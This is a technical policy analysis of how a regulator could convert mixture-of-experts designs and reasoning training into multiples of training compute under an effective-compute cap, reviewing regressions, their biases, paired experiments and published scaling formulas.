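A regression can use information about who made a model instead of the date. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set such as Llama 2 that shares a training recipe at several sizes. They summarised each model's benchmark scores in a few numbers, the first of which accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. They then fitted a separate line for each family, relating this first number to the logarithm of training compute. Each line slopes upward and explains more than 90% of the number's variation within its family, but the lines differ between families.

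They then asked how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would have needed to match each of the others. If P is a model's capability on some task, and the Llama 2 line is P = w × log(compute) + c, the answer is:

log(Llama 2 equivalent compute) = (P − c)/w

This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the base period, although the paper doesn't use that name. As a check, Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 smaller models, then used them to predict the results of 30 larger ones on harder tasks. Predictions from capability were much more accurate than predictions from raw training compute. They attribute this to compute not being comparable across model families.

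The formula expresses the regression in terms of price. It requires the new model's benchmark scores, and it doesn't explain why one family turns compute into capability better than another. A mixture-of-experts family could lie above the Llama 2 line because of its architecture, its data or the skill of its engineers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) starts from a linear relation between the logarithm of a model's error and the logarithm of its compute, with slope b. It adds separate effects for the period, the developer and the model, and converts each into a multiple of compute. An effect δ on the logarithm of the error is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(δ/b). If b is −0.1 and one developer's models have a δ of −0.07, that developer's methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by e^0.7, or about 2. Replacing the period effects with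 quarterly effects or a smooth trend hardly changed the developers' estimated advantages.

Including a developer effect in the regression would help a regulator separate a design's contribution from everything else its adopters do well, but only if some developers have released models both with and without the design.

### Regressions on design features

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing study to the design version. It covers 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each one, it records features of the architecture, such as the number of layers and how the model encodes word order, and features of the data, such as the shares of web pages, books and code.

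They then predicted each model's benchmark scores, first from its number of parameters and training tokens alone, and then with whichever other features improved the predictions. They made these predictions with a combination of many decision trees instead of a linear equation. The table shows the average size of the prediction errors for models left out of the fit.

| Benchmark | Error from scale alone (percentage points) | Error with other features | Reduction |
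|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge, with five examples) | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

The extra features helped on every benchmark, though by only about 3% on one mathematics test. The remaining errors are large for a regulator's purposes. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points on a test, a typical error of 3.5 points corresponds to a factor of more than 2 in compute, and an error of 6.9 points to a factor of almost 5.

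Apart from scale, the most important features were those describing the training data. Models trained on a larger share of code scored better on programming, but those with more than about 20% to 25% code did worse on language tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this by training their own 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed with the regression. The agreement is encouraging, although the models were small and the researchers stopped training early.

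Architecture mattered much less. Liu and colleagues studied three refinements common in recent transformers: rotary position encoding, simpler rescaling of the numbers inside the network, and a more efficient form of attention. After a correction for the tendency of small, noisy comparisons to exaggerate effects, the refinements were associated with gains of about 1.5, 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points. Experiments also suggest small gains. Byrnes reports that five small improvements tested by Gundlach and colleagues, including rotary encoding, together improve compute efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5.

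Liu and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models and models with training after the first stage, which are the designs that cause problems for a cap. They describe the choice of features for such architectures as an open problem. Decision trees also extrapolate poorly, because their predictions stay flat beyond the largest models in the sample, and a regulator would usually be asking about a larger model.

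Two smaller studies include architecture among their features, each for one narrow kind of reasoning, and their results seem to disagree. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models interpret "if" sentences and finds that neither openness nor architecture reliably predicts accuracy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares 19 open models and finds that architecture alone accounts for 42% of the variation in task success. Adding model size raises this to 43%, and adding how the models reason, such as whether they had reasoning training, raises it to 91%.

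The 42% figure is probably a poor measure of the effect of architecture itself. Recent open models often combine a mixture-of-experts design with reasoning training, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models do, so a regression on architecture alone picks up the effect of both. A sample of only 19 models offers few chances to observe one without the other.

### When developers choose compute knowing their methods

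None of these regressions can include everything that makes one developer better than another. Whitfill shows how this distorts the 2024 estimate. He simplifies the equation to the part that depends on data and adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a developer uses data than others do at the same date:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − s(Y − Y₀) − βε

Nobody outside the company observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. This would not bias the estimates if ε were unrelated to the amount of data, but developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

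Developers with better methods might train on less data or on more, and the direction of the bias depends on which. A company with excellent methods might beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to pay for more. The models with the most data would then come from developers who use it poorly, so data would look less useful than it is. The estimate of β would be too small, and the estimated rate of progress, s/β, would be too high. Alternatively, the best-run companies might have both the best methods and the most data. Data would then look more useful than it is, and the estimated rate would be too low.

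One comparison suggests that the first kind of error could be large. Ho and colleagues estimate β at about 0.04, but experiments that avoid this bias by varying the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give about 0.37. Dividing s by a number nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If efficiency grows by 0.96 a year in natural logarithms, methods become about 120 times as efficient in five years, and a training run then needs only about 8 × 10^22 raw FLOP to reach a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP. At one-ninth of that rate, methods become 1.7 times as efficient, and reaching the limit takes about 6 × 10^24 raw FLOP.

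Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one, which is that the two exponents are hard to distinguish using their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the curves from their regression and from the experiments have similar slopes over much of that range.

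Selection also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap under Whitfill's own formula. For selection alone to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, a developer with ten times as much data as a contemporary would have to use it so inefficiently that it had only about 1.3 times as much effective data. Some companies may have wasted data on that scale, but it is hard to believe this was normal for a decade.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how much a milder bias would matter. He kept the dates and data sizes of the real models, set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, and generated artificial losses with different correlations between ε and the logarithm of the amount of data. The regression gave an average rate of 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume. But a moderate correlation was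 enough to more than double the estimated rate or cut it by almost two-thirds, and a regulator would not know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

Epoch AI's post, written by the regression's lead author, accepts that the argument is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". It still treats progress of several times a year as likely, partly because different methods and individual cases support it. The post also lists a later estimate of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 40, by Whitfill and two co-authors. This is no lower than the estimate Whitfill had criticised.

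### The same bias in an architecture coefficient

The argument applies to architecture as well as to the amount of data, because laboratories choose both. The estimated coefficient on a new architecture is its true effect plus the average unrecorded advantage that its adopters had over other developers who used the same compute at the same date.

Suppose a mixture-of-experts design adds 3 points to a model's score and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10, so the design's true gain is equivalent to about doubling compute. The table shows how the estimated gain changes if the adopters' other methods are 2 points better or worse than average.

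| Adopters' other methods | Estimated effect | Estimated gain | Raw FLOP allowed under a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 5 points | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Average | 3 points | 2.0 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 points worse | 1 point | 1.3 | 7.9 × 10^24 |

In the last row, an average developer could reach about 1.6 × 10^25 effective FLOP, 60% above the limit. Both directions are plausible. A difficult design may appeal most to laboratories with strong engineers, who would do well with any design. It may also appeal to laboratories short of compute, which have the most to gain from an efficient design but may have worse data than average.

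Release decisions add a further bias because, as Liu and colleagues note, developers are more likely to publish a new architecture when the model turns out well. A regression on released models leaves out failed attempts, which makes the architecture look more reliable than it is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction for noisy comparisons doesn't solve this, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how many attempts failed.

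Developer effects like those in the "Secret Sauce" paper would remove bias that stays constant within each company, but not bias from other changes a company makes when it switches designs. If a developer moves from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model and rebuilds its training data in the same year, the design's coefficient would still include the effects of both changes.

Estimates of the transformer's gain provide a partial test of how serious these problems are. The regression put the gain at a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found 6.3 to 26 against LSTMs, and OpenAI found 61 against an older translation system. The regression's interval covers the full LSTM range but not OpenAI's figure, although the comparisons differ in their tests and baselines. The experiments also give another reason to doubt the full ninefold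 correction, because dividing the logarithm of the gain by nine would reduce the regression's estimate from 7.2 to about 1.2, far below the experimental results.

A regression on released models can roughly estimate a large efficiency gain once about a hundred models with the new design are available. But an interval from 3.3 to 45.7 is too wide for setting a limit, since the lower figure would allow 14 times as much raw compute as the higher one. The estimate would also arrive years after the first runs that needed approval. Ho and colleagues say that their method can't reliably measure individual innovations and that experiments are better suited to doing so.

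Whitfill proposes two remedies. One is to find an outside event that changed how much compute some developers used without affecting their methods, and to estimate the effect of compute from that change alone. For an architecture, the event would have to push some developers towards the new design for reasons unrelated to their skill, data or budget, and it is hard to think of one. The other is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, so that a developer's skill can't influence how much compute each design gets. Paired training runs do much the same for a new architecture.

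## How much training compute is a mixture-of-experts design worth?

Published estimates of the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones range from less than 2 to more than 7. They also differ on whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size. Most of these figures come from paired training runs, so differences in skill between developers can't explain the spread. Much of it arises because "mixture of experts" covers very different designs and because researchers trained their models on different amounts of data.

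### How a token passes through the experts

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part draws in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward parts with a set of expert networks and a router that chooses among them. In such a layer, each token goes through four steps:

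1. The attention part updates the list of numbers that represents the token.
2. The router uses this list to calculate a score for every expert.
3. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, while the rest do nothing.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores, and passes the result to the next layer.

Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven routing, so that a few experts don't end up with most of the tokens.

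*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixture-of-experts models, points out that adding experts barely increases compute, because the number used for each token stays the same. The extra experts do add parameters, so the total and active parameter counts can vary independently.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to see how such choices affect efficiency. The table describes Ling-mini-beta, a model the researchers built to test their results.

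| Characteristic | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion |
| Experts in each layer | 384, plus 1 shared |
| Experts that process each token | 12, plus 1 shared |
| Activation ratio (share of experts active per token) | 13 out of 385, or 3.4% |
| Granularity (higher for smaller experts) | 12 |

A developer knows all of these before training starts, as a cap requires. But researchers define granularity differently. Tian and colleagues divide twice the model's width (the length of the list that represents a token) by the width of an expert. Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) use four times the model's width, so the same expert has double the granularity. In *Slicing and Dicing*, granularity is the expert's size relative to a dense feed-forward part, so it falls as experts get smaller. The figure of 12 is also approximate, because the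 widths that Tian and colleagues publish for Ling-mini-beta give 10.7 under their own definition.

*Slicing and Dicing* describes designs that mix large and small experts in the same layer. No single number is enough for these designs, even if a regulator settles on one definition.

### What a paired comparison involves

The comparison of LSTMs and transformers by Gundlach and colleagues shows how much work goes into a fair pair of runs. They trained both designs on the same web text, divided into tokens in the same way. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. For each design, they then fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute:

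L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the loss falls, was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Each design also needs its own settings. For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates (which control how far each training step moves the parameters) at each of eleven model sizes. Dropout, another setting, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that earlier researchers had recommended for LSTMs, and 5.9 without it. On the fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the transformer's measured advantage at the low end of the experiments.

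A paired comparison therefore measures the design fairly only if the laboratory tunes both models as well as it can. Under a cap on effective compute, a developer would have a reason to tune the old design carefully and the new one carelessly, because a smaller measured gain would allow it more raw compute.

These experiments also tested whether gains multiply, as the design version of the regression assumes. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from each of several refinements by removing one at a time from a modern transformer. The product of these estimates and the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer was 21.7, but the measured total gain was 7.9. For four refinements made after the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33, or 2.7 when comparing individual training curves instead of fitted ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest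 that removing one part from a modern design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. If so, separate coefficients for each feature would overstate the gain from a complete design.

### Repairing a coefficient that changes with scale

The transformer's advantage was 7.9 at about 10^15 FLOP and 29 at about 3 × 10^16. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26, the figures that Epoch AI quotes.) A regression with a single coefficient for "transformer" can't match both. The remedy is an interaction term, which lets the effect of the design vary with compute:

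capability = a + k × log10(C) + g × x + h × x × log10(C/C₀)

The variable x is 1 for the new design and 0 for the old one, and C₀ is a reference amount of compute. The coefficient g is the design's advantage at C₀, and h is the number of points by which that advantage grows with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain, which was 10^(g/k) before, becomes:

gain = 10^((g + h × log10(C/C₀))/k)

If we measure capability as −log10(L − 1.9), both curves become straight lines whose slopes are the fitted exponents. The LSTM's slope, k, is 0.067, and the transformer's is 0.093, so h is 0.026 and h/k is 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The gain is 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP, so the formula gives about 30 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, close to the measured 29.

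With the interaction term, the regression gives an estimate of about 4,000 at 10^22 FLOP. Without that term, a regression fitted to the smallest runs would still give 7.9, which is about 500 times too low. The same regression fitted only to large models would give too high an estimate for small ones.

The 4,000 is an extrapolation, since the largest transformer run took only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude below the point where the 4,000 applies. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar extrapolation for all the innovations they consider together. Their revised paper gives a total of 3,360 for a leading 2023 run of about 10^22 FLOP. The first version gave 6,930 for that year and 21,400 for a 2025 run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

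They also tested how much the 2023 total depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they made the gap 25% larger or smaller while holding fixed the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The curves fit the data well, with an R² of at least 0.98, but a close fit within the range of the experiments does little to ensure accuracy so far outside it.

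### Comparisons in which the advantage shrinks

Early evidence on mixture-of-experts models suggested an interaction term with the opposite sign. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained six dense models and four mixture-of-experts models at Meta, all on 300 billion tokens. The largest had 1.1 trillion parameters, with 512 experts in every second layer, two of which processed each token. They interpolated between models to estimate how much compute each design needed to reach a given level of performance.

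On text from sources outside the training data, the gain was about 4× compared with dense models trained with 2 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and about 2× compared with those trained with roughly 3 × 10^22. On unseen text from the same sources as the training data, the gain was 8× to 16×, so the choice of test mattered at least as much as the scale.

Further training could even reverse the advantage. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, a mixture-of-experts model with 207 billion parameters scored 70.5% before fine-tuning and 42.2% after. A dense model with 125 million parameters, trained with less than a tenth of the compute, scored 50.7% after fine-tuning. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model in the same way, and they note that other methods might suit the mixture-of-experts models better. The result may reflect poor settings rather than a weakness of the design.

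Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tried to remove the ambiguity about parameter counts directly. They defined a model's effective parameter count as the size of the dense model that would perform equally well. Their equation for the loss contains an interaction between model size and the number of experts, and solving it for the dense model gives the count. For 64 experts and one of their routing methods, the fitted values give approximately:

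effective parameters = 97 × N^0.834

N is the size of the dense model to which the experts are added. Because the exponent is below 1, the advantage shrinks as N grows.

| Original size, N | Effective parameter count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |

The ratio reaches 1 at about a trillion parameters, and above that size the formula implies that experts would hurt performance. The formula is an early version of what a regulator needs, a conversion from a new design to a base-period one. But Clark and colleagues stress that the values hold only for the 130 billion tokens on which they trained every model. The count also measures model size, not compute. Multiplying it by 6 and by the number of tokens gives the compute for a dense model trained on the same data, although a developer free to use more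 data might match that model's performance with a smaller model and less compute.

Holding the data fixed probably explains much of the decline. In the Meta experiments, the smallest dense model had 2,400 training tokens per parameter and the largest had 23. Each expert processed about one token in 256, or 1.2 billion in total, regardless of its size. Tian and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the best mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more data. At 10^22 FLOP, their formulas give about 180 billion tokens for a dense model and 320 billion for a mixture-of-experts model. With a fixed supply of text, a large model with many experts is therefore further from its best performance than a dense one.

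### A formula in which the advantage grows

Tian and colleagues increased the data along with the compute. They first found the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed between updates) for each compute budget, then varied one design feature at a time while keeping compute per token constant. They define efficiency leverage as the compute-equivalent gain over dense transformers, judged by loss.

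Three patterns emerged. The gain rose as the activation ratio fell, all the way down to the lowest ratio they tried, 0.8%. It was greatest at a granularity of about 12 and lower for larger or smaller experts. And it grew with compute. With their fitted values, the combined formula is:

gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 × log10(C) + 0.0167 × (log2(G))² − 0.117 × log2(G))

G is the granularity, and Â is approximately the activation ratio plus 0.0163. The added constant limits the benefit of making the ratio smaller. The logarithms are base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, because these bases reproduce the paper's results. The log10(C) term makes the gain depend on scale, as h does.

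Consider a planned run of 10^22 FLOP with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12:

1. Â is 0.031 + 0.0163, or 0.0473.
2. The compute part of the exponent is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22, or −0.444.
3. The granularity part is 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585, or −0.205.
4. The gain is 0.0473^(−0.649), or about 7.2.
5. The effective compute is therefore 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The same design has a gain of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 11.5 at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26, compared with 2.4 for transformers and LSTMs.

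Because the gain depends on the size of the run, a regulator applying a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP has to find the raw compute C for which C × gain(C) equals the limit. For this design, C is about 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, where the gain is 11.4. A regulator who instead divided the limit by 4.6, the gain from experiments at 10^20 FLOP, would allow runs of up to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the formula is right, a run of that size would reach 2.7 × 10^25 effective FLOP, almost three times the limit.

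### How good is the evidence for sevenfold?

Tian and colleagues fitted the formula to measured gains below 6 and found that it also predicted the higher ones well. They then trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, although the dense model has 7.2 times as many active parameters. The claim that the new design is more than seven times as efficient is based on this comparison.

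The dense model was trained on far more text than is usually most efficient for its size, so a larger dense model might have reached the same loss with slightly less compute. The standard equation for dense transformers that Gundlach and colleagues reproduce implies a saving of about 7% for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 630 billion tokens.

The method of counting compute matters more. Multiplying parameters by tokens leaves out part of the attention compute, and that part is a larger share of the smaller model's total. If the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, the maximum both models support, including that part reduces the ratio from 7.2 to about 6.

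The two models differed in ability despite having equal loss. Ling-mini-beta's average benchmark score was slightly higher than the dense model's, at 45.5 against 44.0. But it scored 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 51.8 against 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test. The gain would therefore be much smaller if measured on reasoning than on programming. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability would have to measure the gain on tests of that ability.

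### The estimate of at most 2

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models because routing is difficult to get working at very small scales. Instead, they used earlier studies to set an upper limit of a twofold compute gain. One study of image models had found a gain slightly less than twofold. In another, a dense model with twice the compute clearly beat the mixture-of-experts model, which implies a gain well below twofold. They gave less weight to a report of a threefold gain because the study behind it had not compared the designs at their best for each compute budget.

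The formula from Tian and colleagues mostly reconciles this limit with the sevenfold gain. For a design that activates a quarter of its experts, with a granularity of 2, it gives a gain of 1.7 at 10^20 FLOP and 2.1 at 10^22. Early designs typically sent each token to one or two large experts, while newer ones such as Ling-mini-beta send it to a dozen small ones. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of increasing the number of experts have appeared since the period they studied, and that these improvements may depend on scale.

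| Source | Estimated gain | Effect of scale | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | 2 to 4 on unfamiliar text, 8 to 16 on familiar text | Shrinks | 300 billion tokens, 2 of 512 experts active |
| Clark and colleagues | 3.1 at 1 billion parameters, 2.1 at 10 billion | Shrinks | 130 billion tokens, 64 experts |
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most 2 | Assumed constant | Earlier studies, number of experts held constant |
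| Tian and colleagues | 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 at 10^22 | Grows | Data increased with compute, 3.1% of experts active |

A yes-or-no characteristic for "mixture of experts" would average over all these designs. It would give too little raw compute to a developer using an old-fashioned design and too much to one using hundreds of small experts. The activation ratio and granularity explain much of the variation that this characteristic would miss.

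The amount of data and the quality of tuning explain some of the rest. Ludziejewski and colleagues reported gains above 10 and found that smaller experts were always better. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the definition of granularity, the other study's lower activation ratio, and its use of the same training settings at every scale. They can't say how much each contributed, because the two studies differ in all three.

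### Theory and newer scaling laws

A theory of why experts help might supply the missing interaction term without expensive experiments. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on a model's error that is proportional, apart from slowly changing factors, to the sum of three terms:

N_a^(−2β/d) + N_a/n + T × ℓ × k × log(eM/k)/n

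N_a is the number of active parameters, and n is the number of training examples. The constants β and d describe how smooth the pattern in the data is and how many dimensions it has. The last term accounts for routing in a model with T layers, texts of ℓ tokens, and k active experts out of M.

The first two terms are the same as for a dense model with N_a parameters, and extra experts only increase the third. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the limit as a worst case. If it described actual performance, the dense equivalent of a mixture-of-experts model would be its active parameter count, and the experts would bring no gain. In the accompanying experiments, the loss rose with the routing term with up to eight experts for each active one, but fell again with larger pools. With four active experts, going from 16 experts to 64 reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37.

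The likely reason is that experts specialise, which the theory doesn't cover. The runs were small and used one learning rate throughout, so the turning point at eight may not carry over to large models. Still, the reversal is a reason not to fit a straight line to the number of experts.

Newer experiments add characteristics to the list. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a separate equation for each granularity, relating loss to total parameters, sparsity and data. Each equation accurately predicts the loss of the largest models left out of the fit, but combining the equations requires a term for granularity. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best division of compute between experts and attention shifts towards the experts as compute grows. A division that is best for a small run therefore gives the experts too little compute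 in a large one. The effect on efficiency may be small, since Tian and colleagues found little difference in performance when attention took between 20% and 50% of the compute.

Most of this research holds the rest of the model constant, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out. The published coefficients may no longer apply if a developer also adopts a new form of attention. In *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), the best training settings stayed about the same when researchers doubled the number of experts and halved their size, but shifted when the activation ratio changed. A laboratory that tuned one model and reused its settings at other activation ratios would therefore mistake some of the effect of poorly tuned settings for an effect of sparsity.

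### How well the hedonic method fits

Of the new kinds of model, mixture-of-experts designs are most like the computer with more memory than any before it. Developers can declare their main characteristics in advance as numbers, and researchers have already trained designs with activation ratios above and below 2%. Laboratories can also still train the dense alternative, so the coefficients need not come from released models, which would introduce biases. The formula from Tian and colleagues is in effect a hedonic regression estimated from experiments.

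Its main weakness is that those experiments were much smaller than the runs a cap would affect. The fitted data end at 3 × 10^20 FLOP and the one large test was at about 10^22, but the regulator in the example needs the gain at about 10^24. If the value of 7.2 at 10^22 is correct but the growth beyond it is uncertain, the raw limit under a cap of 10^25 effective FLOP would vary as the table shows.

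| Growth in the gain beyond 10^22 FLOP | Raw FLOP allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| As in the formula | 8.8 × 10^23 |
| Twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale | 6.0 × 10^23 |

The highest figure is 2.3 times the lowest, which is a serious uncertainty for a legal limit but much smaller than the 14-fold range from the regression on released transformers. Paired runs at 10^23 FLOP would reduce it, although if the formula holds, a dense model would need almost 10^24 FLOP to match the new design at that scale.

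This range covers only the uncertainty about scale, for one measure of loss and well-tuned models. The regulator would also have to check the coefficients on the abilities it wants to limit, and have someone other than the developer tune the dense models. It could then reasonably use an experimental formula with an interaction term to set a provisional limit for designs within the range already tested, with a safety margin of at least a factor of two.

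## Can reasoning-trained models be converted into training compute?

Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which has one level of capability when its training ends, a reasoning-trained model has many, because its score also depends on how much reasoning it writes before it answers, and users can change that with every question. Its developer also chooses how much compute to spend on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Base-period language models used very little of either input, so a regulator can't use base-period data to estimate how much training compute each is worth.

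### Counting the two inputs

Reinforcement learning for reasoning repeats a short cycle thousands of times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this version for most of their experiments:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of working per answer.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, which depends on whether the solution is correct.
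3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the same problem and adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

The operations are easy to count. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. If an 8-billion-parameter model generates 768 answers per cycle, averaging 10,000 tokens each, one cycle takes 8 FLOP × 8 billion parameters × 7.68 million tokens, or about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

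Researchers often report chip-hours instead of FLOP, which can mislead a regulator who counts FLOP. Khatri and colleagues found that training became much more efficient when the chips that generate answers no longer waited for the chips that update the model, which they attribute to less idle time. An idle chip performs no operations, so the saving from less idle time is not an efficiency gain in effective compute.

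The reasoning a model writes when answering users adds nothing to its training compute, however long it is. Many models now have an effort setting that controls the length of this reasoning. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) plots test scores against cost per task for three OpenAI models at several settings, so each model appears as a curve instead of a point. For every Terra setting, Sol or Luna has a setting that either scores higher at no extra cost or matches Terra's score at a lower cost.

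### Estimates of the gain

Davidson and colleagues converted such improvements into compute in 2023, before reasoning-trained models existed. They reviewed improvements that developers make after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or choosing the best of several answers. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than 20-fold, though the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Compute used after pre-training can therefore add far more capability per FLOP than pre-training does.

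In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They compared OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning-trained model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They estimated the compute needed to match o1 from an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9. They repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models and two mathematics tests, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They think the OpenAI reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

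The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. The fitted curve also mixes older and newer GPT models, so it includes other improvements in method, which makes compute look more productive than it was. This may lead to an underestimate of the gain from reasoning training, for the same reason that too high a value of k does in the design version of the regression.

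The gain also varies by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which they had pairs of models, and reasoning models barely beat the others at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. One explanation is that mathematics gives reinforcement learning a clearer signal, because a program can check a mathematical answer but not a short story. The pattern has exceptions, including a visual test on which reasoning models do notably better. Benchmarks tend to contain questions whose answers can be checked, so an average across them probably overstates the gain on other work.

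As of November 2026, Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* contained no newer estimate of the gain, but its capability index allows a rough update. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Over two years, the difference is 16 points, which is equivalent to about 40 times as much compute at 10 points per tenfold increase. This is probably too high for reasoning training alone, since developers may also have given their reasoning models the best data and the largest budgets.

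The comparison still depends on the subject tested, even for the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on the software-engineering index Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. If 10 points on either index correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, Astra leads by a factor of 1.6 on the general index and Fable leads by a factor of 2 on the software-engineering index.

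### How scores rise with reinforcement learning

A single multiplier for reasoning training also ignores how much of it the developer did. Khatri and colleagues measured this relationship in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours, most of them with an 8-billion-parameter model. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and recorded the share of correct answers, the pass rate, every 100 training steps. This equation describes the results:

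R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the improvement from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The curve predicted long runs well. The researchers fitted it to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half closely followed the extrapolation. It did similarly well for a mixture-of-experts model, when they fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours and continued to 45,000. So a developer could forecast the rest of a run partway through, at least for problems like those in the training data and with a recipe as stable as the researchers'.

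The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one early experiment, calculating the model's final outputs with more precise numbers raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers during training slowed progress at first but eventually raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. Some recipes that looked better after a little training fell behind later. Small paired runs are therefore a poor guide unless researchers also estimate the ceilings.

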